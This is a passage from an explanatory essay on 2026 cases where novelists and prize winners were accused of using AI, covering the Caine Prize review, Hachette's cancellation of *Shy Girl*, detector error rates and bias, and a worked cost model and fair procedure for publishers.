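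The affair also produced one of the few public checks where the number of texts tested is known. Someone ran all the winning stories since 2012 through Pangram, without their authors' express permission, and Kejera reports that it found at least some AI use in stories by Nazir and two other writers. Five winners a year over 15 editions makes 75 stories, so Pangram apparently found no AI use in about 72. Even if all three flags were wrong, the error rate would be about 4 per cent among authors who write many kinds of English.

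About 55 of those stories date from 2022 or earlier, so ChatGPT can't have written them. If none of the three flagged stories is among them, Pangram made no mistakes on them, but with so small a sample its true error rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent. There are also only 15 African winners, too few to compare with the other regions. The best detectors make so few mistakes that a proper test would need something like 1,000 older stories from each country. If the error rates for two countries were 0.1 and 1 per cent, the test would find about one false positive among the first country's stories and ten among the second's.

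Checking every winner of a prize treats those winners equally, but somebody still has to choose which prizes to check. If people scan the winners of the Commonwealth and Caine prizes but not the winners of prizes that mostly go to white Americans, African and Caribbean writers will face more accusations even if the detector is equally accurate for everyone.

Granta also stopped publishing the regional winners, which affects writers nobody has accused. Each year, five writers, most of them from outside Europe and North America, lose a place in a famous magazine.

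### How the Caine Prize cleared its winner

On 6 October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter". The story first appeared in The Shallow Tales Review, according to *BP Interview Exclusive* (2026) on Brittle Paper, a site about African literature. Within days, Vauhini Vara, a journalist who has long covered AI and writing, published *Yet Another Literary Prizewinner Seems To Be AI* in the Atlantic.

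Vara's main evidence was a result from Pangram, which classified the whole story as AI-generated except for an excerpt from another author's poem. That exception fits a generated story that quotes a human poem, but it would also fit a detector that misclassifies Kundizeza's style but not the poet's. Vara also called the story "bad – maudlin and full of tired tropes", as allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026) reports, but a person could easily have written a story with those faults.

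Kundizeza answered that the story was his own and drew on his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic collapse. *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that he also rejected the suggestion that differences from his earlier work counted against him, saying a writer can change style or improve a great deal in five years. He told the Associated Press that AI is "in certain ways biased against us" and that people should not use it against "natives who seek to write about their own experiences". He added that he didn't know these technologies well.

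The Caine Prize opened a review on 11 October and published the result on 11 November. Its interim director, Susi Owusu, led the work. The reviewers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. They also collected documents from the author and the magazine, and had an independent digital forensics investigator analyse the metadata of his drafts.

Four Word documents from before the final submission showed up to 27 hours of writing and editing. Kundizeza had the idea in April 2025 and finished the story that June, after "considerable communication" with the poet whose work inspired it. The review found no evidence that he had used generative AI to produce the story, and the trustees confirmed the award and called the matter closed. They also said that detectors alone can't reliably establish who wrote something.

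The messages with the poet may be the best of this evidence, since the poet presumably has copies. The 27 hours are less persuasive if they come from Word's counter, and drafts from 2025 are too recent to rule out ChatGPT. A comparison of the four drafts would be more convincing, but the prize's statement doesn't mention one. It also doesn't name the investigator or explain what the metadata showed beyond the files and hours.

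Finding "no evidence" of AI doesn't prove that Kundizeza wrote every sentence, but it's a reasonable basis for leaving the prize with him. Somebody examined his files and spoke to people who had seen the work develop, whereas the accusation relied mostly on one detector and a critic's opinion of the prose. Because Pangram had a low error rate in outside tests, its result is still some evidence against him, but it's weaker evidence if the Atlantic checked many other stories before it found this one.

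Mutsaka (2026) reports in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* that Kundizeza said he was "relieved" and called the allegations unnecessary. For 2027, the Caine Prize will require AI declarations from publishers that submit stories and from shortlisted writers. It will also give judges guidance on raising concerns and publish a procedure for reviewing them, so writers under suspicion should know in advance what the prize will examine.

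### Whether the penalties differ

The cases of 2026 had very different endings, and the evidence differed too.

| Writer | Main reason for doubt | The writer's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falade | An editor's concern, then reportedly conflicting answers | AI for research only | Agents withdrew the book |
| Mertens | A Pangram result | Eleven drafts and a notebook | Agent dropped her the same day |
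| Orélien | Pangram results, later AI tags in files | Denied that AI wrote any sentence | Lost a prize nomination and two publishers |
| Nazir | Style and a Pangram result | Dictates his work | Misconduct allegation failed |
| Kundizeza | A Pangram result | Four drafts and interviews | Kept the prize |
| Wolfe | A Pangram result | Denial through a lawyer | Kept her publisher |
| Jaenada | His own admission | Three small uses | Kept the prize |

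The cases of Kundizeza and Mertens are fairly similar, because Pangram flagged the work of both and both had several drafts. Kundizeza kept his prize after a month-long review, while Mertens lost her agent within hours. If institutions always treated African writers more harshly, we would expect the opposite. But the two institutions had different interests, since the Caine Prize exists to support African writers and an agent in the middle of a sale has to reassure buyers quickly.

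Critics most often cite the pair of Orélien and Jaenada. Entangled Text's *Prix Goncourt winner Philippe Jaenada admits he used* (2026) reports that the Goncourt academy removed Orélien's novel from its longlist in September over suspected AI use. His Quebec publisher announced a month later that an analyst had found AI tags in his files, so the academy acted on weaker evidence than the public has now. The headline of Franceinfo's *L’écrivain Thélyson Orélien accusé d'avoir utilisé une IA* quotes the academy's president, Philippe Claudel, as having said of the accusation that "one must be very careful". The academy gave its prize to Jaenada in November.

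Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner After AI Review* (2026) appeared alongside a headline about "questions of double standards" over Jaenada. The questions are fair, but the order of events weakens the comparison between Jaenada and Orélien. Jaenada admitted using ChatGPT only after he had won, so the jury may not have known about it when it voted. The cases also differ, since Jaenada described three small uses, while Orélien's accusers claimed that a machine had written whole passages.

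A more revealing difference is that people largely took Jaenada's word for how little AI he had used. His count of three depends on his own account, as does Falade's claim that he used AI only for research. A publisher that would ask one of them for drafts and chat logs should ask the other too.

An experiment could test this better than seven cases that differ in many ways. Researchers could send 200 editors the same chapter from a human-written crime novel published before 2022, with the same detector report suggesting AI use. Half the editors would be told that the author was a Nigerian student, and half that he was a white American student. Each editor would choose between making an offer, asking for drafts and dropping the book. If 50 per cent dropped the Nigerian's book and 30 per cent the American's, the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance. A second round without the detector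 report would show whether editors also become suspicious of one author more readily.

### What African critics and others make of the accusations

Many critics see the accusations as part of an older problem. In a commentary, Arts Lounge NYC calls the allegations against Falade a form of modern gatekeeping. The Radical Books Collective, an international group that organises book clubs and literary events, told its followers that "digital lynchings" of Black authors were continuing, and named Nazir, Falade and Orélien. The label "Black authors" is the group's own, and Mutsaka, who quoted the group, did not state the three men's race.

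Kejera describes AI detectors as unreliable and biased against "non-standard" speakers of English. This criticism applies more to the detectors of 2023 than to the best current ones.

In *How to read postcolonial writing*, an essay Global Voices quotes at length, Lina Abushouk puts more of the blame on judges and publishers. She says they have rewarded the same dense atmosphere and images of poverty for so long that a language model can reproduce the formula. She compares Nazir's prize to the British publisher Faber's enthusiasm in the 1950s for the Nigerian novelist Amos Tutuola, whose irregular English it valued as a sign of authenticity. She argues that incoherence that would disqualify a European writer is treated as authentic when the writer comes from the right place. If she is right, the bidders who reportedly excused Falade's odd sentences made the same mistake.

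Her argument also suggests how honest writers could come under suspicion. If models have learned the formula from postcolonial fiction, someone who writes in that tradition may sound like a model without having used one. The Commonwealth winners from before 2022 are some evidence that Pangram can usually distinguish the two, but a reader who relies on a list of suspicious phrases may not be able to.

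In *Op-Ed*, the Nigerian culture journalist Aromolaran (2026) argues that the debate over the allegations skips the question of whether anyone should care if African writers use AI. Aromolaran also argues that African literary circles have yet to rethink old assumptions about authenticity. Jarrel de Matas, who teaches health humanities at the University of Texas Medical Branch, told Global Voices that AI can help people get past language barriers. He accepts its use for outlining and research if the writer discloses it, but thinks a writer who asks it for ideas gives it some authority over the work.

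Courquet-Lesaulnier (2026) writes in *People Love AI. Unless They Think a Black Writer Used It* that publishers demand proof of human work from Black writers who succeed, yet use AI themselves to write marketing copy and rejection letters and to help edit manuscripts. She quotes the publishing executive Keith Riegert as saying that "you use AI or you die at this point".

Publishers can reply that nobody buys a novel for its marketing copy, and that an author who promises original work must keep that promise. That is a good reason to care about AI-generated text in Falade's book, whatever one thinks of AI in literature, but not to ask him for more proof than a white novelist with the same contract. Prize organizers are freer than publishers to adopt Aromolaran's view, because they can change their rules to admit AI-assisted or even AI-generated stories, provided every entrant knows this before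 submitting.

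## Deciding what to do when doubt remains

An agent or publisher can question the author, run a detector and compare the drafts, and still not know whether a book contains AI-generated text. By then bidders are usually waiting, or the publication date is getting closer. Any choice may be a mistake, and who the mistake would harm depends on the choice.

### Five choices and who pays for them

The table assumes the author has denied keeping any AI-generated text. The suspicion is true if the book still contains a substantial amount of such text.

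| Choice | If the suspicion is true | If the suspicion is false |
|---|---|---|
| Pause and investigate | The publisher or agent pays for the check but may avoid a much larger loss | The author waits and may lose nervous bidders |
| Go ahead on the author's warranty | The publisher risks a scandal, unsold copies and gaps in its copyright, and has to recover the advance from the author | Nobody loses much, unless readers accuse the author later |
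| Renegotiate with disclosure | The author rewrites passages or accepts less money, and the publisher can describe the book honestly | The author accepts less money for no reason, or confesses to something untrue |
| Withdraw before publication | The author loses the sale and the agent loses the commission | The author also loses their good name, and the publisher loses a good book |
| Cancel after publication | The publisher writes off copies and marketing, and readers have already paid | The author loses most, and the publisher may also face a claim for breach of contract |

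A publisher can go ahead most easily when a book already sells. Simon & Schuster did so with *Daggermouth*, and its spokesperson said of H.M. Wolfe that "we stand behind her and her work", according to the Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished. Tuhin Chakrabarty, whose research raised the suspicion, asked in the same article why the publisher would drop a novel that people were enjoying.

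Renegotiation works only if the author admits to using AI, and authors have reason to fear admitting it. Emma Dries, an agent at Triangle House Literary, told the Journal that she had turned down a non-fiction writer whose work excited her after the writer admitted to using AI often, though only for inspiration.

An agent who suspects AI can decline a manuscript before taking the writer on. In *Are Agents Running Your Work Through Pangram?*, the agent Kate McKean (2026) wrote that she would probably pass on a stranger's manuscript if she suspected AI, even if she loved it, and that another agent would take it if the writer was honest. A private refusal does far less damage than a public withdrawal, but the writer never learns of the suspicion and can't answer it. If many agents distrust the same stylistic habit, an honest writer could get dozens of rejections without knowing why.

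### How Hachette dropped *Shy Girl*

Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. It found enough readers for Hachette to buy the rights. Hachette's Wildfire imprint published it in Britain that November, and its Orbit imprint planned an American edition for spring 2026.

Some readers already suspected that the book was written with AI. According to Natalie Wall's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, a Reddit user who claimed to be a book editor argued this in mid-2025, complaining that almost every noun had an adjective in front of it, that similes described most actions, and that descriptions came in threes. Plagiarism Today's *Book Publishers Have a Major AI Problem* (2026) dates a Reddit thread to March 2026, so there were probably several threads. It also mentions a two-hour YouTube video that accused the book and passed a million views.

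If Wall's date is right, the complaints began before Hachette's British edition came out. The industry consultant Thad McIlroy, whom Publishers Weekly quotes, found it hard to believe that nobody at Hachette knew about the complaints, since publishers buy self-published books largely because of what people say about them online.

The New York Times then took evidence of AI use to Hachette. The Post (2026), a student newspaper in Ohio, reports that the Times shared an analysis by Pangram that put the novel at 78 per cent "AI generated or assisted". That figure includes assisted text, so it is not the share of words a model wrote. James Taranto, an editor at the Wall Street Journal, later wrote that a blogger had traced Pangram's copy of the book to a piracy website. Anyone relying on the result would need to know which edition that copy contained.

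Hachette cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one about a day after the Times contacted it. Whitney Foster's *Tried by Algorithm* dates the newspaper's call to 19 March, but litlaughluv's *A Major Book Release Was Scrapped Due to AI Accusations* gives that date for the cancellation. The Washington Times (2026) also puts the cancellation a day after the call, so the Times probably called on 18 March. The British edition had sold about 1,800 copies.

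Hachette said that it had carried out a long and thorough review of the text. Foster argues that the process was broken whether or not Ballard had used AI, because the decision came within 24 hours of the call. The New Publishing Standard, a trade site, says the newspaper's evidence prompted the review. If so, the review can't have been long. One day is enough to read a novel and scan it with software, but hardly enough to trace passages through drafts and question everyone who worked on them.

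Hachette may have started its review earlier, because of the readers' complaints. That would make its description of the review more accurate, but it would also mean the company kept selling the book in Britain while it had doubts. Hachette hasn't published the review's dates, methods and findings, which would show which account is right.

### Ballard's explanation and her legal action

Ballard denied using AI herself. She said an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version had used it without her knowledge. She told the Times that the affair had changed her life and that her mental health was "at an all time low".

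Her explanation is testable. If it is right, the manuscript she sent to the editor should contain little or no AI-generated text, and the one the editor returned should contain a lot. Her emails with the editor would date both versions. Hachette might have been able to re-edit and publish the earlier version instead of cancelling the book. There is no public sign that the company asked for that version.

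The explanation would clear Ballard of lying, but her warranty would normally still cover the editor's changes. Plagiarism Today argues that the person named on the cover is responsible for everything in the book, especially if it is self-published. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who repays the money, but a poor basis for calling an author a cheat, since she may have trusted the wrong editor.

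Reports differ on Ballard's legal action. In March, Publishers Weekly quoted Ballard as saying she was "pursuing legal action". In July, Plagiarism Today wrote that she had said she was preparing a case against the editor. Dan Holloway, in *Hachette Pulls Horror Novel Over AI Allegations; Author Sues Publisher*, reported that she was suing Hachette, but he cites no court filing and may have misread her remark.

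Jane Friedman wrote in late November, in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (2026), that nobody seemed to be suing publishers, agents or detection companies over such accusations. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and an author who sued would have to hand over drafts, messages and any chatbot records during discovery, when each side must give the other its relevant documents. Friedman was not discussing suits against freelance editors, so Ballard may still have a case in progress, but none of these accounts names a court.

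### Hachette and Europa compared

Falade's agents at Europa Content acted before his book was in print and claimed less about it than Hachette did about *Shy Girl*. They wrote that they could no longer authenticate how he had written it. Hachette said that it was protecting "original creative expression and storytelling", which invites readers to conclude that *Shy Girl* was neither original nor creative. Wall points out that a cancellation looks like a finding of guilt even if the publisher is only unsure. Europa's careful wording was more accurate than Hachette's, but the withdrawal still made Falade look guilty.

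Europa says it also questioned Falade at least once. It is not known whether Hachette spoke to Ballard before it decided. McIlroy wrote that the company "threw Mia Ballard under the bus" without giving her a chance to defend herself in public. SmarterArticles similarly complains that Falade's case had no tribunal, no standard of proof and no appeal.

Hachette had less time, because it was already selling *Shy Girl* in Britain and each further copy sold could have angered another reader. But it could have suspended sales for a month while it checked. Minotaur didn't plan to publish Falade's novel until 2028, so a month's delay would have mattered even less there. Only the foreign and television auctions were urgent, and Europa could have paused those while somebody examined Falade's drafts. The agents may have already heard enough to decide, but they haven't said publicly what they heard.

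The two firms also had different duties to their authors, because a publisher has to do what its contract promises, while an agent would normally argue for giving the author more time. When Falade's agents lost confidence in him, he lost both the deal and the people who would normally have argued on his behalf.

### What the lost commission shows

The strength of Plagiarism Today's argument from the lost commission of at least $300,000 depends on what the agents expected to lose by staying.

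The agents had not yet received their $300,000 commission. If Minotaur planned to pay the advance in four equal instalments, the first would have brought the agency $75,000. The rest depended on the deal going ahead, which became less certain once an editor had voiced a suspicion. If the agents gave the deal an even chance, the commission's expected value was about $150,000.

Now suppose that a scandal after publication would make editors wary of the agency's other clients and cost it $1 million in later commissions. On these invented figures, withdrawing the book makes financial sense once the chance of such a scandal exceeds 15 per cent. The agents could have believed the book was probably genuine and still been better off withdrawing it. If a scandal would cost only $200,000, the chance would have to exceed 75 per cent, and the withdrawal would suggest much stronger doubts. Outsiders don't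 know which figure is closer to the real cost.

Withdrawing the book also damaged the agency, which makes the argument somewhat stronger. Gerald regretted the "firestorm" it caused, and he must have expected some embarrassment in front of fourteen publishers. He may also have had a non-financial motive, since an honest agent can't keep vouching for a book after losing confidence in the author's account.

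But the *Wild Horse Country* case shows that an agent may give up a great deal of money on disputed evidence. After a publisher reported one Pangram result, Sara O'Keefe gave up her commission on deals in several countries within a day. Friedman writes that the publisher was reportedly Cornerstone, part of Penguin Random House UK, and that some agents were angry with O'Keefe for not defending her client. Her sacrifice, like Europa's, shows how worried she was, but it doesn't establish that she was right.

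### A worked decision

Suppose a publisher has agreed to pay $500,000 for a crime novel but has not signed the contract, and one of its editors suspects the author used AI. All the figures in this example are invented.

If the suspicion is true and the publisher goes ahead, it loses $1 million on average, after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. If the suspicion is false and the publisher drops the book, it loses $300,000 in profit. It can also pay $20,000 to have the drafts examined and follow the result. The examination catches 80 per cent of the books that contain AI-generated text and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those that don't.

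If there is a 20 per cent chance that the suspicion is true, going ahead costs $200,000 on average (20 per cent of $1 million). Dropping the book costs $240,000 (80 per cent of $300,000). Investigating costs $72,000, made up of $20,000 for the examination, $40,000 for the cases where it misses AI writing and $12,000 for the cases where it wrongly finds it.

| Chance that the suspicion is true | Go ahead | Investigate | Drop the book | Cheapest for the publisher | Cheapest if the author's loss counts too |
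|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20,000 | $39,000 | $294,000 | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| 20% | $200,000 | $72,000 | $240,000 | Investigate | Investigate |
| 60% | $600,000 | $146,000 | $120,000 | Drop | Investigate |
| 90% | $900,000 | $202,000 | $30,000 | Drop | Drop |

The last column adds the $500,000 that an honest author loses when the publisher wrongly drops the book. If the publisher counts only its own money, it should drop the book without investigating once the chance exceeds about 55 per cent. If it also counts the author's loss, the threshold rises to about 77 per cent. Between those two figures, dropping the book at once saves the publisher money but may cost an honest author far more.

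Real cases can easily fall in that range. In the earlier example, where only one book in 50 was AI-generated, a flagged book had a 66 per cent chance of being AI-generated. If the only evidence were an editor's hunch, the chance would usually be much lower.

Time pressure can change the decision. If pausing cost $200,000 instead of $20,000, perhaps because a rival might buy the book in the meantime, investigating would never be the publisher's cheapest option. The publisher would go ahead if its suspicion was below about 23 per cent and drop the book if it was higher. This makes hasty decisions likely during an auction. If all the bidders agreed to wait for the same examination, none would gain by moving first, and pausing would be cheap again.

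The publisher can also reduce what it stands to lose. It could pay $50,000 on signature instead of $125,000, and the rest of the advance on publication. An honest author would have to wait longer for some of the money but would keep the deal.

### A fair procedure

The agent or publisher should first pause the sale in every country and send the bidders a neutral message saying that a question about the manuscript needs checking. An agent who has real doubts shouldn't keep collecting offers from bidders who haven't heard about those doubts.

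The publisher should then give the author the allegation in writing. It should identify the passages, the suspected use of AI and the promise it would break, and include the full report from any detector. Friedman suggests that a publisher might open the conversation with "I can tell AI has been involved in some way". That assumes the author used AI, and an honest author might panic or falsely confess to some minor use to please the editor. It would be better to show the author the pages and ask how they were written.

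Ten working days would be a reasonable time for a reply. The author should be free to consult a lawyer, because an agent who is worried about other clients may no longer be a reliable adviser. Putting the questions and answers in writing would prevent disputes like the one between Falade and Gerald about who asked what.

If the reply doesn't settle the matter, an independent examiner whom both sides accept should look at the drafts. The publisher can pay the fee. The Caine Prize used an outside forensic investigator and finished in a month. Forty hours of work at $200 an hour would cost $8,000, which is a small expense for a book with a $2 million advance but too much for one with a $10,000 advance. For a small book, the publisher could instead reread the manuscript several times and talk to the author privately, as McKean did with a client she suspected.

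Friedman doubts that drafts will convince anyone. A writer can load notes and early drafts into a chatbot and ask it to fix the plot or pacing, she says, so having them can even make AI more useful. This is a strong reason not to accept a pile of drafts as proof, but it matters less if an examiner traces the flagged sentences through the drafts, because a model's rewriting would usually show up as an abrupt change.

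The publisher also needs to state how sure it must be that an author used AI. Before signing, it can refuse a book for almost any reason. After signing, the civil standard of "more likely than not" would normally apply, but if publishers cancelled books when they were only 51 per cent sure, nearly half of those authors would be innocent. A publisher should therefore want stronger evidence before it announces that an author used AI. A suitable standard is "clear and convincing evidence", which many American states require for fraud.

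The standard must also specify how much AI use matters. Friedman asks whether a work that Pangram rates as 23 per cent AI-assisted should be rejected, and how an organisation would choose the limit. A publisher could avoid arguing over the percentage by asking whether the author kept wording that the contract forbids. It should decide beforehand what to do if the examiner can't tell. Boréal faced this problem with Thélyson Orélien's novel, when its analysis showed some use of AI but not how much.

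Everyone should keep the matter confidential until there is a decision. The bidders need to know that the sale has stopped, but not that somebody has called the author a fraud. If the book is cleared, the agent should tell everyone who was told that the sale had stopped. If the deal ends without a clear finding, the two sides could agree on a short statement that says so. The author should also be able to ask for a second examiner, and should pay for it unless the first result turns out to be wrong.

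Confidentiality may fail, as when Sneider published Europa's email the night it was sent. Confidentiality also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether publishers treat authors equally. Publishers could address this by reporting how many books they examine, clear and drop each year.

### What the trade had proposed by December 2026

The book trade had no shared procedure by early December. After the *Shy Girl* cancellation, Hannah Bowman, who chairs the committee on AI at the Association of American Literary Agents, asked everyone in publishing to be open about how they use AI. In August she told the Wall Street Journal that agents were "trying to come up with guidance as we go" and that their concerns changed from month to month. An executive at one of the five largest publishers told the newspaper that the company had decided against special contract wording on AI because things were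 changing so fast.

In June, Hachette's chief executive, David Shelley, joined a panel on AI at the US Book Show, a trade event. In *US Book Show Warns Against AI Witch Hunt*, Dan Holloway described publishers there as facing a "detection dilemma". After Boréal dropped Orélien, the blogger Markus Brinsa, in *A Publisher Has Lost Trust in Its Novelist Over AI*, asked publishers to make clear agreements with authors and to explain what a technical finding establishes before the public treats it as a verdict. Both measures would take little effort, and the second would have helped readers understand the AI tags in Orélien's files.

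Kelly Farber, a literary scout, went further and called on agents to take a united approach to AI detection, as "industry witch hunts explode". Scouts advise publishers and producers on which new books to pursue, so they see how quickly a rumour about one manuscript can reach many buyers. The worked decision supports some kind of joint action, because an agent who pauses an auction alone may lose the sale, while a pause that every agent and bidder expects does little harm.

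The Journal found, though, that some agents don't ask authors about AI, some refuse anyone who uses it even for research, and others run detectors. McKean doesn't want to check for AI writing and says she is "not the AI police". She expects 99.9 per cent of agents not to scan submissions, although she mentions a writer whose manuscript an agent had just rejected after a Pangram result. Some agents would therefore resist a rule that they must all run a detector, and such a rule would spread any error in that detector across the whole trade.

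A shared list of suspected authors would be unfair to anyone wrongly placed on it. It would also be legally risky, because literary agencies compete with one another and American competition law restricts agreements between competitors to refuse to do business with someone. Agents could more safely agree on a questionnaire, a standard pause and a pool of examiners, and leave each agency to decide what to do with the result.

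Friedman thinks checking books for AI writing may be temporary. In *Why the AI Detection Scandals Will End* (Friedman, 2026), she predicts that public scandals will fade, because publishers bought the books behind the 2026 cases before tools such as Pangram came into wide use. She expects bans on AI to disappear eventually, and suggests that organisations judge submissions by ordinary editorial standards. That would end the checks, but it wouldn't help a publisher that has promised its readers human writing or needs to know which chapters it can copyright.

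The *Wild Horse Country* dispute became public less than a month after her prediction, even though a publisher had run the detector before the book was in print.
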